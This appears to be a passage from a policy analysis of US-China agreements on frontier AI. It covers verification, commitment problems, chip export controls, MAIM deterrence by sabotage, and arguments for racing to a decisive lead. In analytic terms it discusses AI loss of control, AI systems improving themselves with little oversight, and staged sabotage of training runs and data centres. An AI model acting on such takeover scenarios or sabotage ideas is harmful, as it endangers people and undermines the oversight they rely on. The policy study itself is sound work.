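A limit on every large training run would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to determine whether a run above the threshold was military. Coe and Vaynman note that governments could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including tractors, between the wars. That ban would have been easy to verify but would have done great economic harm. A cap on training would do much less harm, but it would still hold back medicine and business along with weapons.

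Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate behaviour instead of possession. Diplomats have already tried this in cyber conflict, with poor results. Violations are also discovered only after they have caused damage, which may be too late for a danger that arises while a model is still in training.

### Can the checks be narrow enough?

Engineers reasonably reply to this pessimism that inspectors of AI need to learn very little. The sensor at the missile factory let inspectors check one fact without revealing others. Inspectors could do the same at a data centre by tapping its network and repeating computations. Daley calls the aim "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to see for itself what information the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of additional information in six limited tasks, but nobody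 has shown that a whole inspection system could limit leaks against a hostile government.

Weekly reports that confirm only that each training run stayed below the limit also show how often a laboratory starts new runs. Combined with electricity use, satellite pictures and job advertisements, they may show how fast the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley fears a loop in which each government restricts its data for this reason, the restrictions create more doubt about cheating, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. Better monitoring technology could then make agreement harder.

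Another proposal is to move military AI into separate data centres and inspect only the civilian ones. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took this approach. Inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely but had no routine access to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend the arrangement, arguing that Iran would have found complete openness too dangerous. But for AI, an uninspected military site would be the obvious place for a banned training run. The arrangement would work only if those sites were too small to train a frontier model. Inspectors might confirm this by counting the chips that go in, but generals in both countries would want a high size limit.

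Governments could also leave most AI alone and watch only the largest training runs. Daley examines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any run above a threshold in advance and let monitors observe it. The agreement would be easier to accept because it would give warning of large runs without capping them, and it would not affect most companies and military users. But the threshold would miss some of the improvements it was meant to catch, because developers can also improve a model's results without a new training run, by having it reason for longer before it answers.

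These methods could make the trade-off fairly mild at declared sites. Hashes and power meter readings would give a Chinese inspector useful information, but it would be far less sensitive than where Saddam Hussein slept. The methods help much less with undeclared sites, because a credible search has to include places that a government did not expect to show anyone, and some of these will be military.

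Someone also has to decide how much remaining doubt about compliance is acceptable, and engineers cannot settle that. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiating a nuclear test ban, could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents argued that no ban could ever be safe because a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult. Opponents of an AI agreement will have many such methods to cite. Daley therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on which methods of cheating a verification system has to catch, and to test the system against those.

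### The promise a winner cannot make

Even with perfect inspections, states may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, and this commitment problem is most severe when one side could gain a decisive lead. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that holds back is rewarded in every round, and the arrangement lasts because each side can punish the other for ending it. If one side could get its way on everything and expect no effective retaliation, it would have no need to keep rewarding the other's restraint. Promising in advance to behave well would not solve this, because the state would no longer have an interest in keeping its promise.

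A limit on AI can leave states with the means to exceed it later. Suppose the United States and China both stop at today's level and the Americans keep their much larger stock of chips. If the agreement collapsed after three years, the Americans would probably pass the old limit first. China would have to care a great deal about what the Americans would do then.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They are not sure that a decisive lead is possible. But if Chinese leaders expected the United States to gain one and use it to threaten China's survival, they might start a war to prevent it, so reassuring them would also protect Americans.

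Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, ordinary penalties would be trivial compared with the value of a decisive lead. In their model, a public promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominating the other side. Losing a reputation for honesty would probably not be enough, because a country that dominant would depend much less on what others thought of it. Second, governments change. A president who sincerely favours restraint may lose the next election, or may think differently once overwhelming power is within reach.

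An expensive gesture does not do much to reassure rivals either. A government that planned to dominate would pay for one too, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful government from being left alone until its lead is complete. Leaving chips idle is a partial exception, because it also delays the lead.

The measures Washington could take soon are modest. It could appoint officials with a record of caution, instruct government AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. These measures would make an abuse of power slower or more embarrassing but would not prevent it. Some could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that Washington expects to have such weapons.

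Governments would be less likely to accept Patell and Guest's stronger proposals. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that fire only after an attack. Or it could arrange for its own military data centres to lose power automatically if it struck first. All of these depend on correctly judging who attacked whom, and a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might take its chips back.

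The case for trying to reassure China is that its leaders are uncertain as well. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 90 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined chance is 36 per cent. If war would do China 30 units of harm and domination would do 100, and war would certainly prevent domination, they should fight when the combined chance is above 30 per cent. Reassurance that lowered the chance of hostile use from 90 to 70 per cent would bring the combined chance down to 28 per cent, which is below that threshold. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why weak signals might be worth sending, even though no signal could convince a government that was sure of the worst.

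In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller observes that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions over words when the two differ. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AI will add to its power. American companies constantly exaggerate this to impress investors.

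### What Washington does not want to give up

Daley explains the strategic basis for American reluctance. Two states that expect the lead to change hands can both gain from warning each other about large training runs, but a state that expects to stay ahead loses part of its advantage by giving such warnings. Bessent wants to keep the American lead, and METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that this lead could grow.

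President Trump's position on AI limits has shifted repeatedly. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Ten days later he agreed with Xi to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements can be read as roughly one view, that precautions are fine if they do not set the US back in the race. But a limit that mattered would set it back to some degree, so it is hard to see which of the statements a Chinese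 negotiator could rely on.

The administration meanwhile tightened its controls on chips. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had often been able to rent them abroad. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries. These are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

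Domestic politics had a lot to do with the timing of the US rule tightening AI chip exports. The Journal linked the rule to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and members of Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports. The administration was also divided, and Bessent had challenged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the Situation Room earlier that month. American officials knew that the rule might provoke a Chinese response just before the summit, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Chinese officials must find it difficult to tell how much of this is strategy.

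### Why Beijing is wary

American technology controls have been China's main grievance in talks on AI since Geneva. A government that hears warnings about dangerous AI from the same people who restrict its access to chips can easily conclude that safety is another way to hold it back. That suspicion may be unfair to the Americans who worry about accidents, but a cap on development today would keep China in second place. Vaynman and Volpe think China is unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up.

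Chinese specialists tend to look for cooperation elsewhere. Sun Chenghao works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, an influential think tank in Beijing. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) lists verification and "persistent deficits in strategic trust" among the obstacles to cooperation, and expects little openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces in the near future. On military matters, Sun would build on principles that China and the United States have already agreed on, such as human control of nuclear weapons, before starting detailed talks or technical cooperation. But Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

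Sun is more hopeful about cooperation on civilian risks. The two governments could compare their assessments of loss of control, biological dangers and terrorist use, and come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The essay also covers jobs, climate forecasting and help for poorer countries, but it does not propose a limit on AI development.

Chinese officials may also doubt that an American promise would survive the next election. Sun is somewhat reassured that Biden and Trump both agreed to keep talking about AI. But the talks that Biden began in Geneva lapsed when he left office. The United States also withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

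On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

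The proposal gives Beijing something to trade, since both governments would then have restrictions they could relax for each other. It would also give officials the job of deciding whether a model may leave the country. Those officials could one day hold back a model because it is dangerous, though the proposal doesn't commit them to doing so.

### Does the computing gap help?

A large American advantage in chips makes the terms of an agreement much harder to settle, even though it makes compliance easier to check. China has fewer chips to hide, and a secret project would take a bigger share of the chips its companies need.

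If each country could use no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in any one data centre, the owner of Colossus 2 would have to switch off more than nine-tenths of its chips, while Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could carry on unchanged, so Washington would refuse. Beijing would reject a rule that each country halve its largest site, because China's would keep about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the United States' about 580,000. The naval treaty of 1922 did set unequal shares, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio from the start, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

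A common limit on the size of a single training run, set a little above what either country does now, would reduce this problem because neither side would have to give anything up at first. The United States would still lose more in the long run, since its extra chips are meant for larger runs. It might accept that loss if it came to fear the next generation of models more than it feared China. Otherwise, the American lead in chips is probably more of an obstacle to agreement than a help.

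Some people propose that Washington relax its chip controls, which Beijing badly wants, in return for commitments on safety. Sheehan's objection to bargaining over safety applies here. Timing is also a problem, because China would have the chips for years but could drop its new precautions a week later. More chips would also put China closer behind the United States, which in several models makes a race more dangerous.

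Those objections are strong against rewarding China for testing its models, which it has its own reasons to do, but weaker against rewarding it for accepting a verified limit, which would require a real sacrifice. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue only for as long as the other side behaves well, so the reward should be one that Washington can stop. Rented computing fits this much better than exported chips, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in minutes and can see roughly how much the customer is using. The November rule restricts this kind of access. But CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule as temporary, and a licence could carry conditions, so the same rule might later become a way to offer China computing in exchange for monitoring. Chinese leaders would recognise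 that Washington could withdraw the access, and would go on building their own chips.

### Companies, open models and other countries

Companies would have to carry out any limit that two governments signed. Cloud providers, chip makers and laboratories hold most of the records that inspectors would need, and each has secrets to protect from the others and from foreigners. China would also find it hard to believe that an American company was acting independently. According to a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the best human Go players as a sign of American state power.

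In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as special hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join out of self-interest, to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. The cartel could move some military systems out of the dead zone, but a state that wanted to deceive its rival would leave out the identifying features. It also would not slow the training of frontier models, which are civilian products until someone puts them to military use.

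Open-weight models also weaken a two-party limit. A cap on training runs would apply before a model's release, but afterwards anyone can adapt the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. A developer in a third country could build on the best American or Chinese open model. To prevent this, the two governments would have to restrict releases as well as training. Restricting releases would hurt Beijing diplomatically, because it offers open models to poorer countries as proof that it shares its technology. Sun lists open-source cooperation among the ways to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

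An agreement between the United States and China would also depend on other governments. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make essential equipment, chips and memory, and Malaysia and Singapore host data centres that either side could use to get around a limit. The November rule shows that Washington can impose conditions on such countries without their consent, but sustaining those conditions for years would be harder if they supported an agreement the countries had no part in writing. Sun insists that cooperation between the United States and China should not become a "G2", in which two powers make the rules for everyone else.

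Third countries could also supply inspectors who work for neither rival. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral body could see everything and report only whether a state was complying, which would in principle remove the trade-off. But the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, and Chinese officials would want to know what would prevent that from happening again.

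## Would threats of sabotage or a decisive lead work better than agreements?

A government that does not trust inspectors can instead try to protect itself by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, or by getting so far ahead that the rival no longer matters. Both ideas have influential American supporters, and neither requires China's agreement.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

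Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed the threat of sabotage into a full strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They call the strategy mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

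The argument for deterrence by sabotage is that if only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that could disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. On this view, other major powers would sabotage the project before it was finished to prevent either outcome, and a state that expected this would not attempt it.

The sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with a training run so that the model turns out worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the state could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to build large data centres far from cities to limit the deaths from such a strike.

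Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by prevention. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons must survive the attack and it must know who was responsible. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project, so it doesn't have to meet either requirement. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

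MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads it as a forecast that states will use force against rivals racing to superintelligence. Little public evidence supports the forecast so far. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why no threats or sabotage are visible yet, apart from export controls. That is still a good question at the end of 2026, although successful covert sabotage might never become public.

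A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the state making it can detect the rival's bid for a decisive AI lead in time, stop it, and keep the attack from escalating into war.

### Noticing the bid

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Thousands of these systems working together might get far ahead of any rival, with little human oversight. By METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic in October 2026, but people were still directing the research.

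Companies will probably approach the line gradually. If AI does 30 per cent of a laboratory's research this spring, 45 per cent by autumn and 60 per cent a year later, no single step seems to justify an attack. Abecassis also thinks the line is too close to the danger, because a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving a rival almost no time to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

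A foreign government would also struggle to see how far the research had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that compute, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but probably do not reliably predict progress towards superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas the automation of research has no obvious point at which to carry out a threat.

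### Stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice tampering early and restore an earlier copy. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In the AI race simulations Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that companies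 could rebuild damaged sites, spread training over many locations, or move it somewhere hard to hit.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite the threat of sabotage, but argue that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and would have reason to choose less alarming research methods. This is a weaker claim than saying the threat would deter the state, and sabotage looks better suited to slowing the race than to stopping it.

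### Keeping the attack limited

A threat of sabotage may not be believable, because the victim can threaten something worse. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

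If sabotage can only delay a project, a state that wants to deter a rival must also threaten punishment, perhaps by attacking targets unconnected with AI. Abecassis considers this far more dangerous than attacks confined to the project.

A state may also strike too early because it expects to lose the chance to strike later. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 per cent chance that an American project will lead to their domination, which they count as a loss of 100. An attack would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, but would bring retaliation that they count as a loss of 15. Their expected loss is 20 if they do nothing and 17 if they attack at once. If they can wait a year, learn for certain whether the project is dangerous, and attack only if it is, their expected loss falls to 5.

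But if the Americans have protected the project by then and an attack has only a 30 per cent chance of working, the expected loss from waiting is also 17. If the chance is any lower, the Chinese leaders do better to attack now, on a one-in-five suspicion. This is the best argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' advice that states should leave their AI projects vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for a similar reason.

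Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, states would fear a rival's superintelligence and might attack because of faulty intelligence reports. This is largely right. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and call it self-defence against a bid for total power. A government threatened with sabotage is unlikely to see the threat as self-defence, particularly if it thinks it is only helping its companies build better software.

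### The conflict with cyber restraint

A pledge not to attack AI data centres or plant hidden access in them would rule out the mildest forms of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to develop better cyberattacks against threatening AI projects.

An exception for emergencies would not resolve the conflict. Attacks of this kind usually take months of preparation inside the target's network, so a state that wants to be able to disable a data centre next year may have to break in this year. It would then have the same kind of hidden access to data centres that Volt Typhoon gained to American utilities. A pledge that bans such access would also ban this preparation, which would make the exception nearly useless.

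The pledge would leave missiles as the only way to stop an AI project, and no government would fire them lightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a similar danger if AI projects become very resistant to sabotage. They see an advantage in mutual deterrence because it would slow both sides down, but they say it would become "dangerously unstable" once only missiles could stop a project.

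Covert sabotage may also not deter a rival, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and the rival may never realise it was attacked. The sabotage would then cause a delay but not serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, but also that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Such a warning works only if the rival knows who attacked and why. A state also can't easily prove beforehand that it could carry out its threat, because showing how it would break in would let the rival fix the flaw.

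For now the pledge looks like the better choice. Hidden access could cause a crisis at any time, and there is little evidence that it could stop a determined project. Governments could reduce the conflict by protecting only data centres that accept inspection, so a state that expelled inspectors would lose the protection. The other side would not have an attack ready, but it could cut off chips and rented computing while it prepared one. The United States has far more of this economic leverage than China, so Beijing would be giving up more.

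### Could inspections serve both strategies?

Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency too, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres. A state that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and present deterrence as a path to agreement. They think governments will not hurry to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage supplies one. Inspections could eventually supplement spying and sabotage as a basis for deterrence.

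Abecassis argues that using the threat of sabotage to force a rival to accept inspections is circular. The threat applies only if the rival crosses a line, and nobody can tell whether it has without inspections. A state could make some other threat until the rival opened its data centres, but that would be blackmail, which governments tend to resist.

Open threats of sabotage also worsen the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a data centre's power meters and cables learns how to disable it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts inspections only up to the point where they would tempt its rival to attack, so it would accept less inspection from a rival that has said it is ready to attack data centres.

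Sharing information about the scale and purpose of the work could serve both strategies at a tolerable risk. The largest sites are already visible to satellites, so declaring their location and number of chips would reveal little. Inspectors could also confirm whether a site was training a new model without learning the layout of its cooling system. MIRI's preferred version of deterrence needs roughly this information. It would place the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because others can observe these and still have time to act, but it would hold back many useful projects along with the dangerous ones.

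### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a series of essays in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring military power comparable only to nuclear weapons, and feared that a dictatorship might use it to make its rule permanent. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, then use its strength to negotiate international rules.

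Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a coalition of democracies that would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He said that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

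Other supporters of a lead distrust arms control more than they trust superintelligence. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that China is behind in the most capable models and in hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. NIPP expects China to treat an agreement as Germany treated the Treaty of Versailles. It also thinks that treaties which count and cap weapons do not suit AI, because the real competition is over industrial inputs such as chips. This last objection is weakened by the fact that most proposed limits count chips rather than AI systems.

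A seven-month national lead does allow time for safety work, but no single company can count on having all of it. If Anthropic stops to test a model for three months, it may fall behind OpenAI or Google long before a Chinese company catches up. To use the lead for safety, Washington would have to make all three slow down together, and would need some of the monitoring that an international agreement requires.

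The US government would also have to want to use its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also think Aschenbrenner assumed too easily that China would let the United States finish building superintelligence and then accept American rules. They are not convinced that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. If it isn't, American pursuit of a decisive lead could give it a reason to start.

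### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the case for racing using two of its own assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to protect their own survival. They conclude that a race would probably lead to war, loss of control of the superintelligence, or the end of American democracy.

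The first assumption is very demanding, because superintelligence would have to arrive too suddenly for any rival to keep up and would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. A surprise attack that destroyed 99 per cent of an enemy's 600 warheads would still leave six. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If Fearon is right, states have much less to gain from a race, and their rivals have much less reason to start a war over it. However, governments act on what they fear, and Patell and Guest think the fear of a decisive advantage may grow even if nobody can achieve one.

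The second assumption is weaker. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman reply that if China has not understood what superintelligence could do, the United States has no need to race. That is true if the government only wants to be safe, but a government that wants to dominate, or a company that wants the profits, has good reason to hurry while its rivals are unaware.

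The paper's strongest argument is that a lead large enough to give time for safety work may also provoke war, because the rival can see that it is about to lose. A lead small enough for the rival to keep competing leaves no time for that work. Espionage does not solve this problem, because a rival that can steal the models will keep up, and one that cannot may use force.

There may still be a range of safe leads between these extremes. The American lead averages seven months, and China has not attacked a data centre. Fear of nuclear retaliation should widen the range. But as AI speeds up research, a seven-month lead will mean a bigger difference in capability, so it could become more frightening.

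Katzke and Futerman argue that a leap sudden enough to overwhelm every army would leave engineers hardly any time to test their safeguards against loss of control. This follows from the first assumption, but a government will also weigh that danger against the danger of letting its rival go first. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It rates the two outcomes as equally bad, so it races. An agreement that convincingly cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

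According to the argument about democracy, whoever controls a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat China could also defeat the rest of the American government. This should worry Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy. But the argument would not discourage a leader who wanted that power, and it is less persuasive in China, where power is already concentrated.

### How much trust would restraint need?

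Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but their explanation requires this order.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has the higher expected payoff when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), or p is above one ninth. Even poor verification might make a state that confident that its rival is holding back.

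The low threshold comes from treating a state that is left behind as only one point worse off than a state in a mutual race. If the difference is eight points, the threshold rises to 50 per cent; at 32 points, it rises to 80 per cent. The difference should be large if the loser ends up at the winner's mercy, as Katzke and Futerman assume. It is smaller if a mutual race usually ends in war or shared disaster. They are right that verification need not be perfect, but it may have to be much better than their example suggests.

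Fear of a shared disaster does not create trust by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a state that waits stays safe, so a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the loss from the attempt itself, D is the damage if it fails, and π is its chance of success. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 910.

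In the AI race, D is the disaster that follows if the winner cannot control its system, and it also harms the state that waited. If the risk is the same whoever builds the system, D cancels out, and the prize only has to be worth more than I/π, or 10, for going ahead to be worthwhile. A worse disaster therefore does not deter a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Verification and the threat of sabotage are both meant to change that expectation.

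Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI. But they wrote in 2024 with a government project in mind, and the companies now closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public, which makes such a project much harder to distinguish from civilian AI. They also suggest that the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep states from cheating, so their alternative to racing depends in part on the kind of threat that MAIM makes explicit.

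### When threats and leads help an agreement

A threat of sabotage helps an agreement if it applies to a limit that both sides have accepted and can check. The threat can deter a state from breaking the limit openly, which inspectors cannot stop. If the limit applied only to training runs, the threat would have to take effect within days. That is a further reason to limit the concentration of chips, which takes months to change. The same threat undermines an agreement if a state makes it before the two sides agree on a limit, or keeps hidden access to sites that the other side has opened to inspectors. The inspected state would then have good reason to close them again.

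A lead makes agreement easier if the country ahead uses it to make the first concession. The United States could pause for a month to test a new monitoring system and still be ahead, whereas the same pause would put China further behind. The lead also gives Washington knowledge and computing power to offer in return for restraint. But it makes agreement harder once American leaders expect it to become permanent, because they then see little reason to sign anything and Chinese leaders doubt that they would honour a deal. If the lead is growing, the best time to negotiate is before anyone is sure that it is decisive.

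Some researchers at RAND would rather make it less important who is ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to withstand sudden advances in a rival's military AI, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, and rejects threats of preventive war.

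Resilience supports an agreement most clearly when it protects what a state needs to survive, such as its nuclear forces, power grid and hospitals. A government that could survive falling behind for a time would have less reason to attack early, and could accept inspections that occasionally missed something. Protecting the AI projects themselves is less clearly helpful, because security that keeps out thieves and criminals also takes away a rival's means of stopping a project short of war. Governments could reduce that danger by letting inspectors in as they tighten security.
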